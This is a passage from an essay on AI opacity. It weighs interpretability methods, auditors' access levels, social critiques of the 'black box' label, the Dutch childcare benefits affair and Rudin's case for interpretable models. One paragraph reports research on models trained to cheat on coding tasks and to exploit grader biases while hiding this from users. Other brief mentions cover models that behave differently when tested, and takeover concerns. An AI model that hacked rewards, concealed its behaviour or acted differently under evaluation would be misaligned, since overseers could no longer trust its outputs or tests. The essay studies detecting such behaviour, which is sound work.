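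Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose the published examples from those successes. Even in these examples, the explanations capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The replacement is imperfect, and the method does not explain attention, the mechanism that moves information from one word to another. Someone using the method to look for dangerous reasoning could therefore easily miss it.

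This work supports Beisbart's diagnosis. The researchers already had every weight, and they made progress when they found a description with parts such as "Texas" and "capital". But their most consistent finding was that even simple answers involve massive complexity, and apparently only an overwhelmingly large graph could describe it faithfully. So even when the parts have meanings, there can be too many of them to follow.

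### A lens for unspoken words

A more recent method looks for words that a model is disposed to say, whether or not it says them. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. At each word of a text, a language model holds a long list of numbers, h, which each layer of the network updates. The final version determines which word comes next. The researchers calculate how a slight change to h at layer ℓ would affect the final version, at that word and at later ones, and average the result over 1,000 prompts:

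J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Multiplying h_ℓ by J_ℓ gives a rough forecast of the final list. The model's usual last step converts this into a score for every word in its vocabulary, and the highest-scoring words serve as a label for what the model is processing at that point. Averaging over many prompts matters because a result from a single prompt would mix the model's general tendency to use a word with what that particular text required.

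In one example, a user says they took 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and that the pain is gone. While the model was still reading this sentence, the top words included "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". With a normal dose of 1,000 mg, they included "safe" and "maximum". In an earlier version of the model, without the training that turns it into an assistant, the top words for both doses included "pain" and "feels".

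The words also reflect activity that the model uses. When the researchers suppressed the activity the lens picks up, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. They compare this activity to the global workspace, which in one theory of consciousness makes information available to many parts of the brain. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, discuss what this comparison might mean for consciousness, a separate question from whether people can follow the model.

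Gurnee and colleagues also tested the lens on two models that other researchers had trained to misbehave. One had learned to cheat on programming tasks. On 40 ordinary coding requests, words such as "fake", "fraud" and "secretly" often ranked in the lens's top ten at the start of this model's answers, but almost never did for a normal model. The other model catered to supposed biases in the software that graded it during training, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and hid this from users. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among its top 25 words even when the question was unrelated to either, and never appeared among the comparison model's. An older method, the logit lens, found neither word.

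These results are impressive, but the researchers knew what each model was hiding and therefore which words to count. An auditor who did not know might overlook "reward" in a list that also contained "chat", "assistant" and "bot". In its basic form, the lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, and its output for roughly the first third of the layers is mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues also report that the lens misses most of what the model represents.

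Both studies are evidence that opacity is a genuine problem. The researchers know how training works and are probably as used to language models as anyone, so unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain why so much of Claude's behaviour still puzzles them. Brożek and colleagues could reply that neuroscientists know even less about the brain, but even if that is true, it would not help an engineer who has to find out whether a model is hiding something.

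The view with a variable also fits the studies. Researchers need practice to read the graphs, and CK would have had little use for one. But because the view allows for any person and any purpose, it would fit almost any finding about who understands what. A regulator can use it to decide what to ask in a particular case, while Beisbart's diagnosis gives researchers a better idea of where to look for a remedy.

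His use of "opacity" as an umbrella term looks safer for now than his other use of the word. A court can order a company to tell a customer how it used her data, but it cannot make Anthropic hand over a full account of Claude's reasoning, because nobody has one. No single crucial factor seems to explain both difficulties, and reserving the term for one would leave the other without a name.

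## Is "black box" the wrong name?

A term for systems that people cannot follow is useful to courts and researchers, but several critics think "black box" is a bad one. Some say that nothing in a neural network is sealed. Others say that people need to understand much more than the model, or that the phrase helps those who build and run these systems avoid blame.

### A box that developers can open

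In the 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue that people exaggerate the danger of losing control of AI. They describe neural networks as white boxes because developers can read and change everything inside them with almost no effort. A neuroscientist, by contrast, can record from only a small share of a brain's cells, and cannot repeatedly put a person through the same moment with one connection changed. The experiment in which researchers swapped Texas for California inside Claude depended on being able to read and change the network's internals.

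Developers can also use their access without understanding the model. Training adjusted the lender's weights without anyone having a view on what they should be, and it adjusts a large network's weights in the same way. Developers who can push a model towards the behaviour they want may not need to know how it produces that behaviour.

But training corrects only what developers measure. Suppose the lender wants a large network to stop treating a foreign place of birth as a sign of risk. If place of birth is one of the features, engineers can remove it. If the network has inferred it from postcodes and employers, the engineers can change any weight but do not know which ones to change. Critics of the essay compared this to walking past a dumpster that contains a suitcase full of money, which anyone could easily take if they knew it was there. Others agreed that having the weights is a reason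 for hope, but doubted that researchers would learn to read them soon enough.

In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes (2023) treats the choice between "black box" and "white box" as one of his smaller disagreements with the essay. He would still worry about an AI takeover if control were technically easy, because of competition and coordination problems.

### What an auditor may see

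Auditors already use "black box" and related terms to describe how much of a system they may examine. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) distinguishes black-box, white-box and outside-the-box access. Partial access to a system's internal values, commonly called grey-box access, falls between the first two.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor could do at the lender |
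|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs the auditor chooses | Send in invented applications and compare the results |
| Grey-box | Some internal values as well | See the values of units A and B for each application |
| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients, which show how slight changes would affect the result | Trace a score through the model, or retrain the model and see what changes |
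| Outside-the-box | Code, data, documentation, details of deployment and the developer's own test results | Find out which past loans the lender used and how it chose the passing score |

Casper and colleagues report that recent audits of leading AI systems relied mainly on black-box access. They argue that white-box access lets auditors run stronger attacks on a system and interpret it more thoroughly, while outside-the-box access helps them design better-targeted tests.

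None of these terms indicates how much the auditor will understand. Suppose the lender reports scores, and an auditor with black-box access submits three invented applications: one with an income of $10,000 and nothing else, one with only a debt of $10,000, and one with only a missed payment. The weighted-sum model returns 1.0, −0.5 and −1.5, which are its weights. If the auditor knows that the model is a weighted sum, those three queries are enough to work out the whole model.

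The hidden-layer model returns 1.5, −1.0 and −1.0. An auditor who took these for weights would expect the refused applicant, with an income of 4, a debt of 1 and two missed payments, to score 6 − 1 − 2 = 3, but the actual score is 0.5. With white-box access, the auditor could see the hidden units and work out every score correctly, but would still not know what unit A means. So black-box access can be enough to understand one model, even though white-box access leaves part of another unexplained.

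Belrose and Pope are therefore right about developers' access, but "white box" is misleading if it suggests that developers understand what they can inspect. The name is also wrong for most other people, since someone who uses a commercial chatbot through a website has only black-box access.

Even auditors do not agree on what "white box" includes. Casper and colleagues exclude code and methodology, whereas *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) includes the training procedure and source code. It adds that auditors with white-box access typically do not see the training data. It recommends black-box access as the minimum, partly because, it argues, the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That guarantee fails for the models Rost describes, which behave differently when they detect a test. Casper and colleagues want auditors to state what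 access and methods they had, which tells readers more than the label "black box" or "white box".

### Beyond the model

The media scholar Taina Bucher objects to the word "box". *Neither Black nor Box* (Bucher, 2018) argues that algorithms are multiple and changeable, and that they matter only in particular settings. She would ask when an algorithm has influence and on whose behalf, instead of looking for a fixed place where its power resides. *If … Then* (McDowell-Naylor, 2019) quotes a passage from her book in which she locates the politics of algorithms in which aspects of them become available to whom, and who gets to take part in defining them.

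The loan system is a good example of her point. A score of 0.5 leads to refusal only because a manager set the passing score at 1. If the manager had set it at 0.5, the same model would have led to a loan. Someone could understand every weight in the model and still not know why the bank chose that passing score, or who had a say in it.

People also tend to blame either the machine or its staff when both contributed. Carrigan's *Social ontology matters for how we attribute causality* quotes Bucher on a controversy over bias at Facebook, where critics repeatedly blamed either the algorithm or the humans involved. Bucher was puzzled by how few words the critics had for what algorithms do.

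In 2018, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford made the related argument that looking inside an algorithmic system is not enough, because the system also includes people, institutions and rules. They listed ten limits of transparency, several of which concern what happens after disclosure. Disclosure changes little if nobody has the power or the will to act on it, and a firm that does not fear embarrassment can carry on as before. Disclosure also leaves individuals to find the information, interpret it and decide what to do, and not everyone has time to compare lenders' models before applying for a loan.

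Openness can also do harm. Ananny and Crawford point out that it can expose vulnerable people to intimidation, and they share Pasquale's worry that firms will hide the answer among too many documents. They also criticise treating complete secrecy and complete openness as the only options, since a journalist or regulator may need to see a document that nobody should publish.

Disclosure is also limited as a way to understand a system. People often come to understand a system by interacting with it and watching how it responds, which disclosure alone does not let them do. When Google's photo software labelled Black people as gorillas, the engineers had complete access but, according to Ananny and Crawford, could not say precisely where the problem arose. Any disclosure also goes out of date when the developer retrains the model.

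These are good reasons to look beyond the model, but they do not show that looking inside it settles little. A wider study of the lender would also cover the manager, the clerk, the law and the past loans. If the lender refused applicants born abroad more often, someone would still have to find out whether the model or one of these other factors was responsible. Ananny and Crawford accept that access to code may be necessary, though they deny that it is sufficient.

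Looking at the whole bank instead of only the model may not remove the black box either. A rejected applicant sees the application go in and the refusal come out, and knows as little about the managers' meetings as about unit A. To this person the whole bank is a black box, which is close to how Pasquale used the term for finance companies. The social-science objection is stronger as an argument against treating the model as the only box worth opening than as an argument against the name.

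Some social scientists think that the usual methods of studying algorithms help to make them black boxes. Carrigan (2019), in *The social ontology of algorithms and the importance of ethnographic technique*, endorses an argument that audits do this when they compare only inputs with outputs, because they treat the inside as unknowable. The criticism is fair when researchers could interview the engineers but don't, though it seems harsh on auditors who have been refused access by the company and might otherwise learn nothing.

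The argument for a wider view still applies to language models. Data & Society's *Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* (2026) argues that how safely and how well a technology works in the real world always depends on bureaucracy, human labour, social conventions and power as well as technical design. Two companies can build chatbots on the same language model and give them different standing instructions, which users may never see. If one chatbot recommends its owner's loans and the other does not, a complete account of the shared weights would leave out the most useful fact, which is that their instructions differ.

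### An excuse for the people in charge

Kroll's *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018) calls the idea of a purely opaque computer system a category error because it treats the outcome of human choices as a property of a tool. Somebody decided that the system was fit for a purpose and had reasons for thinking so. Others can examine those reasons even if they cannot follow the calculation.

He describes two ways to understand a system. *Intensional* understanding comes from knowing what designers wanted the system to do, how they built it to do that, and why they rejected the alternatives. For example, engineers of safety-critical systems start from properties that must always hold. If a pilot's control must move the same surface of the plane every time, they may fit several actuators in case one fails. *Extensional* understanding comes from measuring a system's inputs, outputs and effects.

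Kroll illustrates the second with the news organisation ProPublica's review of COMPAS. It found that the tool wrongly rated Black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. The gap follows mathematically from different arrest rates and a design requirement that a score should mean the same risk for everyone. Invented figures show how this works. In both groups below, 60% of people rated high-risk are arrested again, as are 20% of those rated low-risk:

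| | Rated high-risk | Rated low-risk | Not arrested again | Of these, wrongly rated high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, 1,000 people | 500 | 500 | 600 | 200 (33%) |
| Group B, 1,000 people | 250 | 750 | 700 | 100 (14%) |

As with Burrell's comparison of refusal rates, people can discover the gap without seeing the model's weights, and here the design requirement also helps explain it. This example strongly supports Kroll's argument, because the weights would probably have been a distraction.

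Kroll's broader conclusion, that no system is wholly inscrutable, is true but weaker than it sounds. A lender may have good evidence that its network predicts repayment while nobody knows why the network refused a particular applicant. Choosing such a network makes the lender responsible for the opacity but does not reduce it. Kroll concedes that the mechanisms of learning methods are generally difficult to understand, but replies that using these methods carelessly is a choice, and that we should call it malpractice when a controller deploys inadequate technology.

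Kroll's method also suits a loan model better than a language model. A lender can write down what its model is for and check whether borrowers repay, but a chatbot's developer cannot list everything people will ask of it, so there is no complete specification to test it against. The developer can still record why it released the chatbot and what it tested, and Kroll's demand for those records applies equally to chatbots.

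Kroll worries that people who call a system's effects unforeseeable are excusing its failures in advance. Campolo and Crawford (2020), in *Enchanted Determinism*, find a similar excuse in how researchers and journalists talk. The title is their term for talk that presents deep learning as magical and beyond present science, yet able to detect patterns that reveal people's identities, emotions and character. They connect it to the sociologist Max Weber's view that modern societies had replaced mysterious forces with calculation. Deep learning is calculation too, but even experts call it magic. In Campolo and Crawford's view, such talk makes the systems seem impossible to question and lets their makers claim they couldn't have known what would go wrong.

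Campolo and Crawford use the example of AlphaGo, a program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. A reporter called one of its moves in the second game beautiful and beyond any human player. They reply that the program was doing mathematical optimisation on a scale no human could match, after training on a huge number of past games. This is a useful correction to talk of genius, but it does not explain why the program preferred that move to another, because optimisation also produced its unsurprising moves.

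Campolo and Crawford are more persuasive about Wang and Kosinski's attempt to infer sexual orientation from photographs, which Sullivan also criticised. They argue that the study's accuracy figures took the place of a causal explanation. Given one photograph of each man, the system was right 81% of the time, against 61% for people recruited online. Wang and Kosinski concluded that faces contain more information about sexual orientation than the human brain can perceive. But a comparison with one group of online workers is weak evidence about what people in general can perceive, and no evidence about whether anyone should be judging sexuality from faces.

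Later critics extend the complaint from particular systems to the whole field's vocabulary. *Any Sufficiently Transparent Magic* (2024) argues that obscure terms let developers claim that they have built something very powerful but bear no responsibility for it. It reports that a privacy centre at Georgetown University announced in 2022 that it would stop saying "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning". In *Smoke & Mirrors*, Thomasen and Kellen (2025) write that critics of enchanted determinism see claims of magic as a strategy for avoiding legal or moral responsibility.

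The phrase "black box" can also work against a company, because admitting that it cannot explain its system gives a regulator a reason to restrict it. ESADE's *Regulating AI Policy Brief* (2024) notes that businesses may not care how a useful system works, while regulators and civic groups increasingly ask whether a model should have to be open to scrutiny before anyone deploys it. Whether ignorance helps a company depends mostly on the rules. It protects the company if victims must prove exactly how a model went wrong, but hurts it if the company must show that the model is fit for use.

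Campolo and Crawford's examples, AlphaGo and the face classifier, show people talking as if systems were magical, but neither involves a court or regulator excusing a company for that reason. In CK's case, the firm still had a duty to explain even though it claimed a trade secret. Such excuses may work better in public debate than in court, though one judgment is limited evidence.

As a warning, the label "black box" can also be too broad. Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, recalls that physicists kept using some Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate a result from many random trials, even though the simulations were inscrutable in practice. Drawing on Humphreys, he says that a network's inscrutability need not be an objection to its usefulness. A regulator who banned everything that fits the label would also ban these simulations.

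### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters over their childcare benefit claims, and many of them fell deep into debt. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. More than a thousand children from affected families went into care, though it is unclear how often the authority's demands were the reason. Several of the worst harms did not come from an algorithm, although the affair is often cited as an example of what black-box algorithms do.

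The authority did use a risk model that learned from past cases. The model scored applications, and officials manually checked those with high scores. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the model used nationality as an indicator of risk, so people without Dutch nationality were more likely to face a check. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials received no information about why an application had scored highly. Both harms came from the model and from the people who chose its features and designed the procedure around it.

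The consequences of a check for a parent depended on the law and on how officials and judges read it. Parents had to pay part of the cost of childcare. Suppose childcare cost €12,000 a year, the state paid €10,000, and the parent owed €2,000 but could prove payment of only €1,800. Under the authority's reading of the law, this parent was entitled to no benefit that year and had to repay the full €10,000, although only €200 was missing. The country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing rule until October 2019.

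Officials caused further harm on their own initiative. They investigated childcare agencies they suspected of fraud and stopped benefits for the agencies' customers as a group. They also recorded many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which shut them out of the usual repayment plans.

If the authority had instead used a simple weighted sum and published it, journalists would have spotted the nationality feature at once, and the authority might have had to remove it. They would have needed only a list of the features, not the weights. For this harm, outside-the-box access mattered more than whether the model was simple or complicated. The parent with €200 missing would have owed €10,000 even if the authority had picked applications for checking at random.

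The affair therefore supports Ananny and Crawford on the size of the debts, but less so on who was checked, since finding the discrimination required someone to look at the model. It also gives Kroll grounds to object to the label "algorithm scandal". People wrote the all-or-nothing rule, and a parliamentary inquiry in December 2020 blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts.

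## Do accurate models have to be opaque?

The Dutch tax authority could have replaced its risk model with a published weighted sum at little cost if the sum had picked out wrongful claims about as well. Many people assume that a model simple enough to read must predict worse, and the usual case for a black box problem depends on this assumption. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth, at least as a general rule. Later authors usually cite the 2019 journal version of her essay, which concerns decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

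1. A post-hoc explanation of an opaque model cannot be fully faithful, meaning that it cannot always match what actually produced the output.
2. For many high-stakes tasks, an interpretable model predicts just as well.
3. So nobody should use an opaque model for those tasks.

Rudin usually calls a model interpretable if someone has restricted its form, either to make it useful to people or to keep it consistent with what they know about the subject. The lender might allow no more than five features, or require that the score never rise when someone misses another payment. She doesn't think one definition could suit every field.

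### Can an explanation be faithful?

Rudin treats an explanation as a second model meant to replicate most of what the opaque one does. If it always gave the same results, people could use it instead of the opaque model, so an explanation of a truly opaque model must sometimes be wrong. If it agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and its reader cannot tell which ones. The local approximation of the hidden-layer loan model has this fault, since it fails for applicants unlike the one it describes.

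A second model can also match the original model's outputs while relying on different factors. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history but not race. Both are correlated with race in the data, so a second model could match the outputs fairly well by using race. The explanation would then wrongly give race as the reason a black defendant was predicted to be arrested. Rudin thinks ProPublica made this kind of mistake when it fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. Her objection does not affect ProPublica's figures on wrongly rated arrestees, which come from comparing scores with later arrests.

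Rudin writes that explanations "must be wrong", which is too strong for explanations that do not try to replicate the whole model. A lender can tell a refused applicant that the loan would have been approved with one fewer missed payment. This leaves out most of what the model does, but it is true, and anyone with access to the model can check it. She objects that several changes may each have been enough, and the lender cannot know which is easiest for the applicant. This makes the explanation less useful, but it is still faithful to the model.

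### A rule list for predicting reoffending

Whether interpretable models predict as well is a question for experiments. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, a paper that Rudin co-wrote, present an algorithm called CORELS that learns short lists of if-then rules. They applied it to the records of 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, who had received a COMPAS score before trial in 2013 or 2014. The task was to predict who would face a new criminal charge within two years. Here is one of the lists, complete:

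- If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict a new charge.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
- Otherwise, predict no new charge.

CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

share of training records it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

where λ is the accuracy that a rule must add to earn its place. In the comparison with COMPAS, λ was 0.005 and each training set had 6,217 records, so an extra rule had to prevent about 31 mistakes.

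The search is hard because there are many possible lists. CORELS had about 122 conditions to choose from. Three of them can be chosen and ordered in almost 1.8 million ways, and each further rule multiplies that number by more than 100. For every unfinished list, the algorithm therefore calculates the lowest value that any completed version could reach. If a complete list already does better, CORELS discards the unfinished one and everything that begins with it. Once it has considered or discarded every list, it has proved that no other list built from those conditions does better on the training data.

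Angelino and colleagues divided the records into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. This produced ten lists, which differed slightly from the one above, mainly in their age bands. COMPAS gives scores from 1 to 10, and the researchers counted a score of 5 or more as a prediction of a new charge.

| | CORELS | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
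| Information used | Age, sex, prior offences | Up to 137 items |
| Who can read the model | Anyone | Its vendor |
| Mean accuracy in ten tests | 66.5% | 66.0% |

Accuracy typically varied by about two percentage points from one test to another, so the half-point gap is too small to show which model is more accurate. Neither model is very good. Since 46% of these people faced a new charge, predicting "no" for everybody would have been right 54% of the time.

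Dressel and Farid (2018) found in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* that a linear model with two features was nearly equivalent to COMPAS with its 137. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*, the two features were age and the total number of previous convictions.

These comparisons are a little unfair to COMPAS, because CORELS was trained and tested on Broward County records, whereas experts designed COMPAS without fitting it to those records. Another opaque model might also do better than COMPAS. Angelino and colleagues partly address this, since their lists were also as accurate as random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. But Broward County may not be typical. *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) confirmed Dressel and Farid's finding that untrained people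 predict about as well as algorithms under similar conditions, but found that the algorithms were more accurate in three other datasets.

Accuracy figures leave out one advantage of the rule list, which is that anyone can find its oddities and object to them. For example, it predicts no new charge for a woman of 20 with three prior offences, but predicts one when she turns 21. A defendant cannot check COMPAS in this way. Being readable did not make the lists fair, though. Like COMPAS, they wrongly predicted new charges much more often for black defendants than for white ones. Angelino and colleagues suggest that this is because the rules predict new charges more readily for people who are young or have prior offences. Black defendants in the data tended to be younger and had an average of 4.4 recorded crimes, compared with 2.6 for white defendants. Anyone can check this explanation against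 the rules. When the researchers included race as a feature, none of the lists CORELS produced used it.

### Secret without being complex

Rudin uses "black box" both for models that are too complicated to follow and for models that a company keeps secret. She thinks COMPAS is secret but not too complicated to follow. Experts designed it from surveys, without any standard machine-learning algorithm, and its documentation suggests that people could interpret it if the vendor published it. The rule list's success is not evidence that people could interpret COMPAS, because an extremely complicated model could also be right 66% of the time.

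COMPAS is complicated in one respect, the number of its inputs. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* objects that it relies on up to 137 variables from a questionnaire, which leaves room for typing errors. If staff enter each of 130 answers with a 1% chance of error, about 73% of questionnaires will contain at least one mistake. For the rule list, which needs only three facts, the figure would be 3%. *Psychological AI* notes that nobody outside the company knows whether COMPAS combines the answers linearly, while Rudin says it seems not to. So "secret without being complex" is a reasonable reading of the documentation, but only the vendor could confirm it.

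As Rudin points out, a firm that sells a simple secret model also has a reason to complicate it. A competitor, like an auditor, could recover the whole weighted-sum loan model from three invented applications, and the firm would struggle to charge for each prediction if customers could print the model on a card.

Because the market rewards opacity in this way, she proposes policy changes. One would ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder one would require organisations that introduce opaque models to report the accuracy of interpretable methods on the same task. The ban would apply only if somebody had found an interpretable model that performs as well. CORELS can prove that it has found the best rule list from a given set of conditions, but if that list didn't match the opaque model, another kind of interpretable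 model still might.

### The Rashomon argument

Predicting reoffending might be unusually well suited to simple models. Rudin gives a general reason to expect simple models to work elsewhere too, which is that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman had named this effect after *Rashomon*, a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

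*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) defines the Rashomon set as all the models whose training error is below a threshold. If L(f) is the error of model f, f* is the best model and ε is the extra error people will tolerate, the set is

R(ε) = all f for which L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε

If the best model gets 10% of the training records wrong and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every model that gets at most 11% wrong.

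The loan model shows why a large set of good models should contain a simple one. Suppose the most accurate weights are 1.03 for income, −0.48 for debt and −1.52 for missed payments, and each could change by up to 0.05 either way without pushing the error over the threshold. Rounding to one decimal place changes a number by at most 0.05, so the weights 1.0, −0.5 and −1.5 must also be in the set. If the weights could change by only 0.005, the lender would need two decimal places. In the general argument, simpler kinds of model take the place of rounded weights. If the good models fill a large enough region, and every complicated model has a simple one close to it, some of the good models will be simple.

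*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves results of this sort, but only under stated assumptions. In less technical terms, the argument needs three things:

- The good models must be numerous and must differ in their predictions. Burrell's digit recogniser has more than 10²⁵ equivalent orderings of its hidden nodes, but they all give the same outputs, so they are no help.
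- Simple models must be able to imitate complicated ones closely, as a polynomial of low degree can sometimes imitate one of higher degree.
- The outcome should be noisy. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) argues that noise produces the Rashomon effect, partly because it forces people to use less complex models, a larger share of which then look about equally good.

Nobody can inspect the whole set for a large problem, but *Interpretable Machine Learning* reports a rule of thumb that the set is probably large if several very different algorithms perform about equally well on the data. They do on the Broward County records. *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning* also describes 350 nearly optimal models built from the same source. All 350 are logistic regressions, a simple kind of model closely related to the weighted sum, so they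 show that there are many good simple models but not how those compare with complicated ones.

Even when the conditions hold, the argument shows only that an interpretable model is likely to exist, since a low-degree polynomial may still mean nothing to a judge. The model may also be hard to find. Rudin mentions a collaborator who spent months trying to build a scoring system by hand, adding and removing variables and rounding the points, before an algorithm helped him.

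### From tables to images

Rudin's strongest evidence comes from tables in which every column has a clear meaning. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition and asked entrants to build a black box and explain it. One team submitted an interpretable model instead and won a prize. Rudin reports that interpretable models performed no worse than black boxes on the competition's data. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) also cites research in which simple models were competitive at credit scoring, and recommends starting with them.

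The team's entry was an additive model, which gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results. The lender could use such a model to subtract 0.5 points for a first missed payment and 2.5 for a second. Unlike in the hidden-layer model, these penalties would be the same for every applicant, so a loan officer could read them from a chart.

Being able to read a model can even improve accuracy. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using data that included records from the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, different algorithms performed within 1% of one another. The researchers improved accuracy much more by reading their models, which revealed errors in the data and false assumptions about its origin.

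Images and sound recordings are different, because a single pixel or sound sample means little by itself. Rudin accepts that the choice of algorithm matters for images and speech, and that deep learning has major advantages with images. The Rashomon argument may partly explain this. There is little uncertainty about what a clear photograph of a sparrow shows, so there is less reason to expect a crude model to do as well as a sophisticated one.

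Rudin's answer is to build interpretability into the network. She, Chen, Li and other colleagues added a layer of prototypes, which are parts of training images that stand for a class, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. The network measures how closely parts of a new photograph resemble each prototype, then adds up the weighted similarities to choose a species. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ones they replaced. A birdwatcher can see which comparisons contributed to the result, and because those comparisons are part of the calculation, this is not a post-hoc explanation. But an ordinary deep network still processes the photograph before the prototype layer. It may match two throats because of their markings or because of the lighting, and the prototypes do not show which.

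If the interpretable model is less accurate, somebody bears the consequences of its extra mistakes. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) accepts that interpretable models are sometimes as accurate as others, but calls a restriction to them "often a severe limitation". Suppose an opaque loan model is right 91% of the time and the best interpretable one 90%. For every 100,000 applications, the interpretable model would make 1,000 more mistakes. Rudin's ban would allow the opaque model here, because no interpretable model performs as well, but it gives no guidance on how much accuracy to give up for interpretability.

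### Simple models can mislead

The argument also assumes that people understand simple models. Burrell's spam filter and Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) both gave some reason to doubt this. *ML interpretability: Simple isn't easy* (Räz, 2024) examines what makes such models interpretable. When there are few features, people can picture both linear models and decision trees as simple shapes, but in other respects they understand the two quite differently. In a linear model, one more missed payment has the same effect on every applicant, so a person who knows how the model behaves in one case knows how it behaves in all of them. How a decision tree treats young applicants may give no clue to how it treats old ones, so a person has to understand how it divides up the cases. Both kinds of model become harder to understand as they grow. A tree of unlimited size can fit any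 finite set of data perfectly, but the simplicity of each branch then does little to make the whole tree understandable.

Räz deliberately leaves aside whether a model is true to the world, but a readable model can do the most damage when it is not. A straight line cannot represent a risk that falls until the age of 40 and then rises. Training may compensate by giving weight to another feature that happens to follow the curve, and a reader would then think that feature is important. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) demonstrates this with mortality data. The researchers knew that only age and body mass index should matter, but as they made the true relationship less linear, a linear model began to use irrelevant features. They argue that a model built from many trees would be preferable even if the linear model were equally accurate in tests. This is a stronger objection to linear models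 than to Rudin's view, since an additive model can represent a curve and still be readable.

### Language models with most of the weights removed

The most direct attempt to build interpretability into language models comes from OpenAI. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to work with very few connections. After each training step, they kept the largest weights and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. An ordinary, or dense, network can spread one concept over many units, but this is harder when each unit has few connections.

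The models learned from Python code, and the researchers tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. One task was to close quoted text with the same mark, single or double, that opened it. To find the parts responsible for each task, the researchers froze units at their average values until they had the smallest circuit that could still do it. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models of similar ability.

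The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and a second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later part of the network uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value, which determines the closing mark. Disabling the circuits while leaving the rest of the network intact generally damaged performance severely.

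Another circuit determines how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted from this that a long list would dilute the signal and lead the model to close too few brackets. The model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence of understanding than a plausible story about the weights, because the prediction could have failed.

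Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense ones of similar ability, both to train and to use. For a fixed number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes a model easier to understand but less capable. Larger models ease this trade-off, but the researchers have had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. They studied only three circuits closely, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

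A follow-up from July 2026, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examines single weights instead of circuits. It finds that a substantial share of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained one at a time, which is not true of the dense models it used for comparison. Its claim that a large fraction of all the weights have explanations also counts the zeros, which are trivial to explain, so the result for the non-zero weights is more informative. The paper does not reduce the compute that sparse models need.

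Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their internal values. When they changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark from double to single and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to write a single mark. This method could one day help people understand models already in use. But the sparse model would then be a second model that explains the first, so Rudin's question about whether such explanations are faithful would apply.

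As Gao and colleagues acknowledge, more capable language models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. For now, Rudin's ban would not affect a leading chatbot, because nobody has an interpretable model that performs as well. Her milder proposal would still require the developer to try an interpretable model and report how much worse it performed.

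## Is explanation wanted for itself or for something else?

Rudin's proposals assume that people need to understand how a model reached a high-stakes decision. But an explanation alone doesn't get a refused applicant the loan. Presumably the applicant wants to use it, perhaps to correct a mistake or to do better next time. If something else would serve those purposes equally well, the lack of an explanation may not matter much.

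According to Beisbart and Räz, the philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that people can describe the goals interpretability serves without mentioning interpretability, and should therefore pursue those goals directly. She also thinks that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, which would make it a poor goal in any case.

### Is the word too vague?

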